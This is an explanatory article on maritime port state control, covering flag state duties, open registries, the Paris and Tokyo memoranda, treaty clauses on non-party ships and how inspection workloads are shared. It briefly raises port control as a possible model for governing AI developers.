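# Port state control: how ports enforce shipping treaties on foreign ships, and whether markets could do the same to AI developers

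## Why do ports inspect ships that other countries register?

Port state control is the inspection of foreign ships by the country whose port they are visiting, called the port state. Its officers go aboard and check whether the ship, its equipment and its crew meet international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions. If they find serious faults, they can order a detention, which keeps the ship in port until the owner fixes the faults. The port state did not register the ship and often has no connection with its owner or crew. Governments in Western Europe built the system in its present form after two tanker wrecks, in 1967 and 1978. Nine regional groups of maritime authorities now run it, and the United States Coast Guard runs a separate system.

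Port state control is a possible model for governing artificial intelligence. A few countries host nearly all the companies that build the most capable AI models. Other countries, which only buy the services, might be able to enforce rules on those companies by making access to their markets depend on compliance.

### The flag state and its duties

A merchant ship takes the nationality of the country that registers it, which is called its flag state. The Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982) gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas, with narrow exceptions such as piracy. It also imposes duties on the flag state, most of them in article 94. The flag state must keep a register of its ships and exercise effective control over them in "administrative, technical and social matters". A qualified surveyor must examine each ship before registration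 and at suitable intervals afterwards. The officers must hold proper qualifications, and the crew must be large and competent enough for the ship. When an accident on the high seas kills foreigners or seriously damages another country's ships or the marine environment, the flag state must hold an inquiry.

In doing all this the flag state has to follow "generally accepted international regulations", which governments have written into separate treaties. Four of them come up constantly in port inspections:

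- SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (1974), covers construction, machinery, fire protection and lifesaving equipment.
- MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (1973, modified in 1978), limits what ships may discharge into the sea and the air.
- STCW, the convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (1978), sets the minimum training for officers and crew.
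- The Maritime Labour Convention (2006) covers employment contracts, wages, hours of rest, accommodation and medical care.

The convention does little about a flag state that neglects its duties, because complaints go to that same state. Another country with clear grounds for concern may report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate and, "if appropriate", act.

Governments have also tried to address the problem through registration itself. Article 91 of the convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define the phrase. In 1999 Guinea argued before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that it need not recognise the nationality of the tanker *Saiga*, registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, because no such link existed, and the tribunal disagreed. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From 'Flags of Convenience' to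 'Flags of Deceit'*, reads the judgment as leaving other states only one remedy for poor control, which is to report it to the flag state. Heidar (2026), the tribunal's president, reads it more narrowly in *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping*, arguing that the judges ruled out one consequence of a missing link, the refusal to recognise a flag, and have yet to decide whether there are others. On both readings, a government that distrusts a foreign register can do very little about the ships on it while they are at sea.

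### Open registries

Some countries register only ships that their own citizens or companies own. An open registry, which critics call a flag of convenience, accepts ships with no real link to the country. Panama, Liberia and Honduras became popular with foreign owners after the Second World War, which Cavalcanti de Mello Filho attributes to lower taxes and lighter regulation. Trade unions objected early on that such registers could not effectively control safety and working conditions aboard.

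Most of the world's merchant fleet now sails under the flags of open registries. *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a statistical overview by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, puts Liberia first with 447 million deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity), followed by Panama with 350 million and the Marshall Islands with 318 million. Together they hold about 45 per cent of the world total. The largest owners are in Greece, China and Japan. ISL, a German shipping research institute, reports in *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* that Greek companies own more tonnage than those of any other country, yet only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, compared with roughly 5,400 for Liberia. ISL puts the ten largest open registries at 55 per cent of world tonnage, while Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites a figure above 70 per cent for all open registries.

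An owner who can choose a register will compare costs, including fees, taxes, and the repairs, surveys and crew training that each flag state requires. A new steering pump costs money this year, but the accident it would prevent may never happen, and if it does, much of the loss may fall on strangers. Most owners still maintain their ships because they would lose money in a wreck too, but an owner whose ship is near the end of its working life has less to lose.

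The register also has a reason to be lenient. Small states may set up registries for revenue, which grows with the number and size of the ships they attract. Some hand the work to companies. *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, asks flag states to supervise private operators that run all or part of a registry for them. A flag state's strongest penalty is to strike a ship off its register, but it then loses the income from that ship, and the owner may move to another register. Owners do this often enough that it has a name, flag hopping, and the voluntary guidelines encourage registries to share information to discourage it. No binding international framework governs the registration of ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026).

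An open registry can still be a good one. The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), the shipowners' trade association, scores flag states on 19 criteria. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one negative mark. Shipowners are customers of these registers, so their ratings should be checked against government data. The *Annual Report 2025* of the Paris MoU (memorandum of understanding), the European inspection agreement, gives detention rates for 2023 to 2025. Inspections of Bahamian ships ended in detention 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 3.2 per cent for the Marshall Islands, 4.4 for Liberia and 5.9 for Panama. Norway's rate was lower, at 1.3 per cent, but all of these are far below Tanzania's 29 per cent and Cameroon's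 32.

These are raw rates, which also reflect the age and type of ship that each flag attracts. Still, they fit Cavalcanti de Mello Filho's argument that a flag state's willingness to control its ships matters more than its size. Critics used to say that a small country could not control a large foreign-owned fleet, but Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that a responsible registry can do so with a few offices in shipping hubs, reputable surveyors and a readiness to strike off bad ships. A few unwilling flag states are still enough to cause trouble for everyone else, because the owner of a dangerous ship needs only one lax register.

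### Surveyors, charterers and insurers

Several private parties also influence a ship's condition. Flag states commonly leave surveys to a recognised organisation, a private body that inspects ships and issues treaty certificates on the flag state's behalf. It is usually a classification society, which mainly writes technical rules for hulls and machinery and certifies that ships meet them. The owner pays for the survey and can often choose among several societies, so a society that is stricter than its competitors risks losing a client. Here too, the conflict of interest does not show up everywhere. The Paris MoU placed only three of the 32 organisations it assessed for 2025 in its "low" category, and none in "very low". However, it warned that the quality of some organisations had measurably declined, after its inspectors attributed more of the serious deficiencies to surveyors' work.

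Charterers, who hire ships to carry cargo, reward owners who cut corners if they look only at the freight rate. Fear of a scandal may lead a charterer to send its own inspectors before signing. Most large ships get liability insurance from protection and indemnity clubs, in which shipowners cover one another's claims for pollution, injuries and wreck removal. Because members share the cost of claims, a club has a financial reason to turn away ships it knows are substandard. Ministers from the European and Asia-Pacific inspection regions discussed these private parties at a 2004 conference in Vancouver on "strengthening the circle of responsibility". The Paris MoU (2021) lists as one result greater openness in naming the owners and charterers of substandard ships.

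The port is the last in this chain to check a ship, after all the others have passed it as fit to sail. *Port State Control*, the IMO's official overview, therefore calls port inspection a "second line of defence" and leaves primary responsibility with the flag state.

### Why the port state sees the matter differently

The flag state collects the registration fee, but if the ship breaks up, the oil usually comes ashore in another country. That country has to clean its beaches, help its fishermen, and explain to voters why the ship was there. It may recover some of the money years later. A port state that is lenient towards a bad ship therefore earns no registration income and risks a large loss, which is nearly the opposite of the flag state's position.

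A port state also has the ship within reach. The flag state has exclusive jurisdiction on the high seas, but a ship at the quay is in waters where the port state is sovereign, and the owner needs to unload and leave on schedule.

The contrast between the incentives of flag states and port states is less clear than it sounds, for three reasons. First, a country that inspects more strictly than its neighbours may lose ships, with their cargo and port dues, to a rival port nearby. That gives neighbouring countries a reason to inspect together, and IMO mentions a level playing field among ports as one of the benefits of regional coordination. Second, many countries are both flag states and port states. Malta belongs to the European agreement and runs one of the largest open registers, while Panama, the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu are full members of the Asia-Pacific one. Third, the port state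 suffers much less when the victims are the crew, who are mostly foreigners and leave with the ship. Yet ports in Europe took up seafarers' cabins and wages before oil, the opposite of what incentives alone would predict.

### From the *Torrey Canyon* to nine regional regimes

In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker on charter to BP, struck a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. It spilled about 120,000 tons of crude oil, which fouled beaches in England and France. Governments responded mainly with new treaties, including MARPOL in 1973, but still left enforcement largely to flag states, the countries where ships are registered.

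The first joint inspection agreement dealt with labour. On 2 March 1978, a date given by the legal database i-law, maritime authorities from eight countries around the North Sea signed a memorandum in The Hague. They agreed to check living and working conditions on visiting ships against the International Labour Organization (ILO) Convention No. 147 of 1976. The unions' long campaign against open registries probably helps to explain why labour came first.

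Two weeks later, on 16 March, the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and broke apart. It too flew the Liberian flag. An American oil company owned it, the cargo belonged to Shell, and more than 220,000 tons of oil washed up in France. *History • Mission*, from the German flag administration Deutsche Flagge, lists the causes as a breakdown of the steering gear, poor monitoring of the ship's technical condition, inadequate crew training and weak safety management on board. An inspection of cabins and employment contracts would have missed most of these problems. It is hard to say whether a fuller port inspection would have caught the steering fault, but the public outcry left governments little patience with an agreement under which inspectors did not check for such faults.

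The replacement took almost four years. Fourteen European countries met in December 1980 to begin work on a wider agreement, and their maritime authorities signed the Paris memorandum on 26 January 1982. It took effect on 1 July. The memorandum is an administrative agreement, not a treaty, so it created no new rules for ships. Its members agreed to enforce existing rules together. According to Paris MoU (2022), these initially came from seven IMO and ILO conventions covering safety, pollution and crew conditions.

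The obvious weakness of a regional agreement is that bad ships can trade elsewhere. In 1986 the Paris ministers urged other regions to take similar steps, and IMO later adopted a resolution promoting regional agreements. Latin American authorities signed the Viña del Mar agreement in 1992. Asia-Pacific authorities signed the Tokyo memorandum on 1 December 1993, and it took effect the following April. Others followed for the Caribbean, the Mediterranean, the Indian Ocean, West and Central Africa, the Black Sea and the Persian Gulf, bringing the total to nine. *Regional Memoranda of Understanding*, from the EU's maritime safety agency (EMSA), describes the later agreements as modelled on the Paris one.

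The Tokyo MOU was modelled on the Paris MOU. Its *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* lists 22 full members, whose officers enforce 15 conventions and protocols. Those officers carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025, the most in the memorandum's history and more than twice the 16,474 in the Paris region.

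## What may a port state do to a ship whose flag state never joined the treaty?

A treaty binds only the states that join it. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, is among the most widely accepted and took effect in 1983. Costa Rica acceded only on 27 November 2025 and became a party three months later, according to the entry *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* in the Dutch Treaty Database. For more than forty years, Costa Rica had no duty under MARPOL to survey its ships or issue the treaty's certificates. An Australian inspector could still have kept a Costa Rican ship in Sydney until it met MARPOL's standards, because Australia has power over its own ports.

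### Why a port can set terms of entry

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives merchant ships no general right to enter a port. It treats permanent harbour works as part of the coast (article 11) and the waters on their landward side as internal waters (article 8), where a state is sovereign much as it is on land. Further out, foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through the territorial sea, a belt up to 12 nautical miles wide, as long as they do not harm the coastal state's peace, good order or security.

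Lawyers used to disagree about whether a port state may turn foreign ships away. In 1958 the arbitrators in a dispute between Saudi Arabia and the oil company Aramco wrote that ports must be open to foreign merchant ships. But in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice treated control over port access as part of a coastal state's sovereignty. Baumgartner and Oliver also write in *Conditions on Entry of Foreign-Flag Vessels into US Ports* that a port state may restrict the entry of all foreign vessels unless it has clearly granted them a right of entry. Such rights usually come from commercial treaties between two countries. Customary law also protects a ship in distress, at least when lives are in danger.

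Two articles of the law of the sea convention presuppose that a state may set conditions for entering its ports, though no article creates that power. Article 25(2) lets a coastal state take "the necessary steps" in its territorial sea to stop an approaching ship from breaching those conditions. Under Article 211(3), a state that sets entry conditions to prevent pollution must publish them and send them to IMO. If several states adopt identical conditions, any of them may ask a passing ship whether it is heading for a port in the group and whether it meets that port's requirements, and the flag state must require the master to answer.

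### No more favourable treatment

Article 5(4) of IMO's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (MARPOL) requires parties to apply the treaty's standards to ships of non-parties as far as necessary to give them no more favourable treatment. Without this rule, an owner could avoid the treaty by registering in a country outside it, and that country would gain ships and fees by staying out. Article 3 alone would leave this gap, because it applies the treaty to ships that fly the flag of a party or operate under a party's authority.

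Other treaties have similar clauses. STCW, the convention on seafarers' training, applies to crews on ships of parties (article III in the text published by the United Nations), but article X(5) extends port inspections to ships of non-parties. The International Association of Ports and Harbors singles this out as especially important. For SOLAS, the main safety treaty, the clause is in the protocols of 1978 and 1988.

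Article V(7) of the Maritime Labour Convention does the same for working conditions. The Bahamas Maritime Authority, which runs a large open registry, explains in *Is the MLC, 2006 relevant for shipowners registered in a country that has not ratified the MLC, 2006?* that the convention does not apply directly to those owners, but that they will encounter it when their ships call at a port in a ratifying country. The purpose is a "level playing field", so that a country does not put its own shipowners at a disadvantage by ratifying.

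These clauses do not bind a state outside the treaty, because they concern what the treaty's members do in their own ports. Before 2026, Australia had a duty to the other members of MARPOL to check a Costa Rican ship in Sydney against MARPOL's standards, but Costa Rica had no duty to build, survey or certify the ship to those standards. MARPOL stopped applying to the ship once it left for the high seas or for a port in another country outside the treaty.

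A non-party state may change its behaviour because its shipowners want access to foreign ports. The United States has never ratified the Maritime Labour Convention, but American ships visit many countries that have. The US Coast Guard therefore offers American owners a voluntary inspection and a statement of compliance that they can show to foreign inspectors.

Article 211(2) of the law of the sea convention, which Costa Rica joined in 1992, requires flag states to adopt pollution laws with at least the same effect as "generally accepted" international rules. If MARPOL's standards count as generally accepted, which is the usual view, Costa Rica had to adopt comparable laws long before it joined MARPOL. But that duty comes from a treaty Costa Rica chose to join, and it would exist even if MARPOL had no clause on non-parties.

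The port state must itself have joined the treaty it wants to enforce. IMO describes port inspection as a check against standards to which the port state is a party. Australia and Chile both belong to the Tokyo memorandum, but its list of ratifications shows that by the end of 2025 Australia had joined the 2004 ballast water convention and Chile had not. Ships take on ballast water for stability, and it can carry foreign species between seas. An Australian officer can check a Chilean ship against the convention, but a Chilean officer has no basis in that treaty for checking an Australian ship.

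### A Costa Rican ship in Sydney

An imaginary Costa Rican cargo ship of 5,000 gross tonnage arrives in Sydney in 2025, before MARPOL takes effect for Costa Rica. Oily water collects at the bottom of any engine room, and MARPOL requires a ship of this size to filter out the oil before pumping the water overboard. A ship whose flag state is a party to MARPOL would carry an International Oil Pollution Prevention certificate, which records that a surveyor has checked the filter. This ship has none, because Costa Rica cannot yet issue one.

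Article 226 of the United Nations convention requires the inspecting officer to start with a foreign ship's certificates and records. If the certificates are valid, the examination normally ends there, because article 217(3) requires other states to accept them as evidence of the ship's condition.

An officer needs "clear grounds" to inspect such a ship further. According to IMO, these exist when the condition of the ship or its equipment does not substantially match the certificates, or when the master or crew do not know essential shipboard procedures. Heavy corrosion or an engineer who cannot start the oil filter would count, but a general suspicion of the flag state would not.

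The Costa Rican ship has no certificate for the officer to accept. Article 226 allows a physical inspection whenever valid certificates are missing, so the officer can go to the engine room without looking for other clear grounds. If the owner has paid a classification society for a statement that the filter meets MARPOL standards, the officer may give it some weight but does not have to treat it as a certificate.

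In the engine room, the officer looks at the filter, the alarm, the pipes that lead overboard, and the book where the crew must log how they dispose of oil. The officer then has the crew run the equipment. IMO revised its guidance on port inspections in December 2025, and the Panama Maritime Authority's *Merchant Marine Circular MMC-379* (2026) warns owners of Panamanian ships that inspectors will now look more closely at what crews can do. If a crew member can't operate a safety or environmental system, an officer may detain the ship even when the system works.

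If the filter works and the crew can use it, the ship may sail without a MARPOL certificate, because the officer checks whether it offers protection comparable to that of a ship covered by the treaty. If the officer instead finds a pipe that bypasses the filter and empties into the sea, the officer may detain the ship. In 2025 the Tokyo MOU recorded 92 oil filter faults serious enough to justify detention, which put them among the ten most frequent kinds of fault at that level.

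Article 219 requires a port state, as far as practicable, to stop a ship from sailing if the ship is unseaworthy under international rules and therefore threatens the marine environment. The Tokyo MOU's test for detention also covers danger to the ship and the people aboard. If Australia detained the ship, it would tell Costa Rica. It could let the ship go to the nearest suitable repair yard, and it would have to release the ship as soon as the owner fixed the fault.

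The owner pays for the repair, and Costa Rica does not have to do anything. The ship must meet the same standard as one whose flag state joined the treaty, but because it has no certificate, it gets a more thorough inspection. That gives owners a reason to want their flag state to join.

Joining the treaty does not settle every case either. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Costa Rica added a reservation about how later amendments to MARPOL will take effect for it. If an amendment takes effect for Australia but not for Costa Rica, an inspector in Sydney will again have to decide which standard applies to a Costa Rican ship.

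### Limits on the inspector

A day in port costs an owner money even if the inspector finds nothing, so IMO asks port states to make "all possible efforts" to avoid undue detention or delay. SOLAS, MARPOL and STCW each entitle a ship that is unduly detained or delayed to compensation for its losses. For pollution enforcement, article 232 of the United Nations convention makes a state liable if its measures are unlawful or go beyond what was reasonably necessary "in the light of available information", and requires it to let owners sue in its courts. Under that wording, an owner has to show more than that the detention was a mistake, because an officer who wrongly concluded from good evidence that a hull was cracked may have acted reasonably.

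A state has little power over a foreign ship that does not call at its ports. Article 21(2) bars a coastal state from imposing its own rules on the design, construction, crewing or equipment of ships in innocent passage, unless the rules give effect to generally accepted international ones. Article 24 also forbids requirements that would in practice deny passage. These limits exist because a ship cannot change its hull each time it passes another country's coast. A ship on its way to a port is also in passage, but article 25(2) lets the coastal state enforce its entry conditions against that ship. Powers to board ships at sea are separate and narrower.

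Article 292 of the convention also provides an emergency procedure for the release of ships. A flag state that is party to the convention can go to court if another party detains its ship and allegedly disregards a rule requiring prompt release in return for a reasonable bond. If the two states cannot agree on a court within ten days, the flag state may apply to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The judges decide only on the release and the bond, and leave the underlying case to the national courts. Only the flag state, or someone acting on its behalf, can apply, so an owner whose flag state takes no interest in its ships may find the procedure hard to use.

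Article 292 is of little use against an ordinary safety detention. Nearly all of the tribunal's prompt-release cases have concerned fishing. In pollution cases the port state must normally release the ship against a bond, but article 226 lets it refuse if the ship would pose an unreasonable threat to the marine environment. The owner of the Costa Rican ship could not get it out of Sydney by posting a bond while the bypass pipe was still in place.

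### Discharges on the high seas

Article 218 of the United Nations convention lets a port state prosecute a ship for something that happened elsewhere, as well as act on the ship's condition in port. If a ship is voluntarily in port, the port state may investigate a discharge from it on the high seas that violated applicable international rules. It may bring proceedings if the evidence supports them, even if the discharge did not affect the port state. Before the convention, normally only the flag state could have acted.

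This power has conditions. If the discharge took place in another country's waters, the port state may prosecute only when that country, the flag state or a country damaged or threatened by the discharge asks it to, or when the pollution has reached or is likely to reach the port state's own waters. Under article 228, the flag state can take over the case by starting its own proceedings within six months, unless the case involves major damage to a coastal state or the flag state has repeatedly failed to enforce the rules against its own ships. Under article 230, a foreign ship can only be fined for a violation beyond the territorial sea. The word "applicable" also leaves it open to dispute whether MARPOL's discharge limits cover a ship whose flag state never joined the treaty.

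States have hardly ever used article 218 to prosecute a high-seas discharge. Evidence is hard to collect because an oil slick in mid-ocean disperses long before the ship reaches port. The port state also has little incentive to prosecute, since it would pay for a difficult investigation into pollution that usually harmed someone else, and the flag state could then take over the case.

The United States, which has not joined the law of the sea convention, prosecutes the same conduct indirectly. American prosecutors charge the shipowner with presenting a false oil record book in an American port, which is an offence on American territory wherever the oil was discharged. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to plead guilty and pay 40 million dollars. The case began when an engineer reported an illegal discharge from the Bermuda-registered *Caribbean Princess* off the coast of England, and several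 of the charges concerned false records.

### Rules that a port state makes for itself

In all these cases the port state enforces standards that governments have agreed on. It can also write stricter rules of its own and make them a condition of entry.

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, the United States set its own hull requirements for tankers trading in its waters, both foreign and American. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required new tankers to have double hulls, with a space between the outer plating and the cargo tanks, and set a timetable for removing older single-hull tankers between 1995 and 2015. MARPOL did not require double hulls at the time. In 1992 IMO's members amended it to require double hulls or an equivalent design on new tankers.

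The EU did something similar after the tanker *Prestige* broke up off Spain in November 2002. From October 2003 it barred single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports, and it moved the final dates for other single-hull tankers ahead of those in MARPOL. IMO's members adopted a similar timetable that December, and it took effect in April 2005. The *Prestige* had been passing Spain on its way from the Baltic to Singapore, so a ban on entering Spanish ports would not have kept it away from the Spanish coast.

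During the months between the two timetables, a single-hull tanker could meet every requirement of MARPOL and still be barred from EU ports. Its flag state could fairly complain that the EU had changed the terms on its own, whereas the Costa Rican ship with the bypass pipe fell short of a standard that most of the world had accepted. In both the American and the European case, the complaint no longer mattered much in practice once IMO's members adopted similar rules. They probably did so in part because shipowners needed access to such large markets. A small port state acting alone could not have counted on the same result.

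### How far may such rules reach?

A double-hull rule concerns the ship itself, which is present in the port. Entry conditions about what a ship did elsewhere before it arrived are harder to justify. Since the 1990s the United States has required ships bound for the Great Lakes to exchange their ballast water in the open ocean. Since 2024 the EU's emissions trading system has made shipping companies pay for carbon emissions, including half of those from voyages between an EU port and a port outside the EU. Much of the conduct these rules regulate takes place on the high seas, where the flag state has exclusive jurisdiction.

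Henrik Ringbom's *The EU Maritime Safety Policy and International Law* (2008) emphasizes the difference between rules about a ship's hull or equipment and rules about its conduct elsewhere. The hull and equipment are physically in port, so regulating them falls within the port state's ordinary power over its territory. The state needs some further justification to regulate conduct elsewhere.

In *Port State Jurisdiction: Toward Comprehensive, Mandatory and Global Coverage* (2007), Erik Molenaar gives more weight to the sanction. He starts from the premise that ships have no general right to enter foreign ports, so a port state that turns a ship away, even for conduct far from its coast, takes nothing that belonged to the owner. A fine or confiscation does take something, and the state needs a firmer legal basis for it. Bevan Marten's 2015 chapter, subtitled *An Expansive Interpretation*,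 also favours a broad reading of port powers.

In *Port State Jurisdiction: Challenges and Potential* (2016), Ryngaert and Ringbom see value in port states protecting interests that all countries share, such as the climate and fish stocks, when flag states fail to do so. They also look for limits on what port states may do. Under such an approach, a port rule is easier to defend if it has a real link with the port, reflects an aim that other states have endorsed, and carries a mild sanction.

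None of these writers doubts that a port state may turn away a ship that fails an agreed standard. They disagree about how far the power to exclude a ship is also a power to regulate it. Even if every condition on entry is a smaller burden than refusal, the right to refuse entry does not by itself justify any condition a state likes, because owners are not always free to stay away. An owner can skip one port without much loss, but a container line that cannot use any EU port loses a large part of its business, and refusal may be a heavier sanction than a fine. On the other hand, if port states could enforce only what IMO's members had agreed, the most reluctant governments would have a large say in how much risk every coastal country bears.

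States have generally tolerated stricter port rules on hulls and equipment, so practice has mostly settled that ports may set them. Practice has not settled whether ports may also regulate a ship's conduct at sea. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the EU could charge airlines for the emissions of an entire flight if the aircraft took off or landed in the EU, but a ruling by the EU's own court on an EU law does not bind other countries. International courts have had few chances to decide the question, partly because owners who want to keep trading tend to comply.

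### A binding agreement for fishing ports

Governments have gone furthest in making port controls compulsory for fishing vessels. They adopted the Port State Measures Agreement through the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in 2009, and it took effect in June 2016. Unlike the Paris and Tokyo memoranda, it is a treaty. It targets illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing, much of it by vessels whose flag states do not supervise them.

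Under the agreement, a foreign fishing vessel must ask permission to enter port and give details of its identity, licences and catch. If the port state has sufficient proof that the vessel fished illegally, it must refuse entry or admit the vessel only to inspect it and take other action against it. If an inspector finds clear grounds for believing that a vessel already in port fished illegally, the port state must not let it land or transfer its catch, and must refuse it fuel and supplies, except what the crew needs for health or safety. The port state then reports its findings to the flag state and others concerned.

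These duties apply whether or not the flag state has joined the agreement. The port state only has to close its port, not prosecute anyone for fishing on the high seas, so it avoids many of the difficulties of article 218. Closing the port can hurt the owner a good deal, because a catch earns nothing until someone lands it.

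## How do the Paris and Tokyo memoranda work, and how do they choose ships to inspect?

The officials who run port inspections of merchant ships agreed among themselves, region by region, on how many ships to inspect, which ones to pick and how to share the results. These agreements take the place of a treaty like the one for fishing.

### What the members promise

Under the Paris memorandum, each maritime authority promises to inspect every foreign ship that the shared system marks as overdue, carry out its share of the region's inspections, and treat all flags alike. It also reports its findings to the other members. The Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019) reproduces the text as it stood in 2018, after 41 amendments. Members have adopted five more since, the latest in force from July 2025, but Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum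 of Understanding on Port State Control* describes the same core commitments.

Inspectors must not have a commercial interest in the port or the ships they inspect. They also must not work for recognised organisations, which makes them more independent than the surveyors whom shipowners pay.

Unlike a treaty, the memorandum creates no legal duties between states, so it doesn't need ratification, which in many countries requires parliament's approval. Its members already have the power to inspect foreign ships and only agree on how to use it. The text mostly uses "will" where a treaty would use "shall", and it leaves each state's existing rights and obligations unchanged. The Paris MoU (2026) calls it a "voluntary agreement".

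Officials can therefore change the rules quickly. The points and intervals used to choose ships for inspection are in annexes. Under the 2018 text, the secretariat in The Hague circulates a proposed change to an annex, and it counts as accepted after three months unless a member asks the committee to discuss it. The change takes effect 60 days later. Changes to the main text need a two-thirds majority of the authorities present and voting, followed by six months in which any member can object.

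The drawback is that members have no court to turn to if one of them neglects its inspections. They rely mostly on embarrassment. The shared database shows every day whether each country is ahead of or behind its annual commitment.

### How EU law makes the Paris rules binding

Of the 27 active members of the Paris memorandum, 22 are EU countries. Their promises under the memorandum are also legal duties, because Directive 2009/16/EC requires them to put much the same rules into national law, including the annual inspection commitment and the method of choosing ships. If Greece neglected its inspections, the European Commission could take it to the EU's Court of Justice. Norway and Iceland apply the directive through the European Economic Area.

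The remaining three, Canada, Montenegro and the United Kingdom, rely on their own laws to carry out their commitments under the memorandum. In March 2026, the British government published a notice for shipowners, *Draft MGN 711 (M) The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026* (2026), to accompany new regulations that implement the memorandum.

The 2018 memorandum recommends that authorities refuse entry to ships with repeated detentions, while the EU directive requires member states to do so.

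The EU amended the directive in 2024, partly to keep its list of enforceable treaties up to date. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/3099* (2024), the amendment entered into force on 5 January 2025, and member states have until 6 July 2027 to write it into national law. Under Recital 5, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), the Commission should add a convention to the list once it is in force and the Paris members have agreed to enforce it, without reopening the whole directive. A decision by a committee of maritime officials can thus lead to a binding duty for 22 countries.

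The EU also influences the committee. Its member states agree on a common position before meetings, and together they have more than the 18 votes needed for a two-thirds majority when all 27 authorities vote. A single objection from Canada or Norway could still stop a change to the main text. The committee also plans its work around EU deadlines. Infomarine reports that the committee timed new methods for rating flag states and recognised organisations to start with the amended directive in July 2027. The Tokyo memorandum will introduce matching methods in January 2028.

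### Databases that connect the ports

The Paris members enter their inspection results daily in THETIS, a database run by EMSA. It combines inspection reports with records of port calls and calculates how risky each ship is and when its next inspection is due.

Suppose an officer in Valencia finds that several emergency lights on a cargo ship do not work, and lets the ship sail to Marseille, where the owner can get spare parts. The master must announce the ship's arrival at least 24 hours ahead, or on leaving Valencia if the voyage is shorter. An officer in Marseille can look up the Spanish report, and any inspection there will include checking whether the crew has fixed the lights. If Valencia has formally reported the ship to the other members, Marseille has to inspect it even if it was not due for inspection. Without a shared record, the owner could hope that officers at each new port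 did not know about defects found at the last one.

The Paris MoU also publishes the results for each ship, so charterers and insurers can look them up.

Tokyo's equivalent is APCIS, the Asia-Pacific Computerized Information System. Members use it to search for ships and submit reports, and the Tokyo MOU publishes the results on its website in real time. APCIS has direct links to the databases of the Black Sea, Indian Ocean, Latin American and Caribbean agreements, but its link to THETIS is "temporarily suspended".

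### Russia and the open registers

The Tokyo memorandum's inspection database, APCIS, runs on computers in Moscow, under the Russian Ministry of Transport. The Paris members suspended Russia from 20 May 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine, but Russia remains a full member of the Tokyo memorandum, and its officers carried out 869 inspections under it in 2025. Australia, Canada and Japan still send their inspection reports to Moscow, although all three have imposed sanctions on Russia. Canada belongs to both memoranda, so it works with Russia under the Tokyo memorandum but not under the Paris one.

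The 2018 text of the Paris memorandum had no procedure for suspending a member, but the agreement's informality made it easier for the other authorities to exclude Russia. Under the Tokyo memorandum, informality has let officials continue technical work with Russia despite the conflict. In 2025, for example, Mexico sent an inspector to Russia on an exchange, and a Russian officer won the Tokyo MOU's annual prize for the best photograph of a deficiency.

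Losing the link between the databases makes inspection less efficient, but an inspector in Rotterdam can still find a ship's Asian record on the Tokyo website or in Equasis, a public database of ship information. In October 2025, the Tokyo committee reviewed work on a backup for APCIS. Dependence on one ministry in Moscow would be an obvious reason for a backup, although any important database should have one.

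Another problem is that three Tokyo members, Panama, the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu, run open registers. They sit on the committee that decides how to choose ships and rate flags, yet they inspect few ships. In 2025 Panama carried out 183 inspections, the Marshall Islands 12 and Vanuatu 4, compared with China's 9,894. The three countries therefore have much more at stake as flag states than as port states.

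There is no clear sign that Panama and Vanuatu have skewed the results in their favour. The Tokyo MOU's 2025 report lists both among the flags with detention rates above the regional average of 3.53 per cent. An outsider would find it harder to notice if a member had weakened a proposed rule in committee.

Paris has a stricter entry test. A new member needs the consent of every existing member, must have ratified every convention the memorandum covers, and must have enough trained inspectors. It also cannot join if its flag had an above-average detention rate in any of the three years before it applied. Vanuatu is on the Paris blacklist, so it would probably fail this test even if it were in Europe.

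### From national quotas to a shared workload

Until the end of 2010, each Paris member aimed to inspect 25 per cent of the individual foreign ships that called at its ports. The UK P&I Club's *New Inspection Regime* (2010), a liability insurer's notice to shipowners, explains that the members replaced this target with a shared commitment to cover all ships visiting the region.

The old quota counted all inspections equally, so a country could meet it by inspecting well-kept ships that were easy to reach. A good ship that called at six countries might receive several inspections in a year, while a bad one could escape inspection by luck. The members had a scoring system to help officers choose ships, but the national target was still based on the number of inspections.

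Since January 2011, the Paris MOU has given more weight to the condition of the ship and its operator when choosing ships to inspect. Its database assigns each ship to a high, standard or low risk class, which determines how often the ship is due for inspection. The Tokyo MOU introduced a similar system in January 2014, after ministers from the two regions had asked for more closely aligned procedures, and said at the time that it had drawn on the Paris model. Officer of the Watch's *TOKYO MoU New Inspection Regime from January 2014* (2013) explained that risky ships would be inspected more often and good ships less often.

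The Paris members still need a way to divide the work. Under the 2018 text, the system first estimates how many inspections the whole region needs, using the average of the previous three years. It then calculates each member's share:

Member's commitment = regional commitment × (individual ships calling at that member ÷ the sum of individual ships calling at each member)

A ship counts once for each country it visits. If a country accounts for 8 per cent of the resulting total and the region needs 17,000 inspections, the country's commitment is 1,360. Countries with busy ports therefore cannot leave the work to their neighbours, but a ship that visits five countries may need only one inspection.

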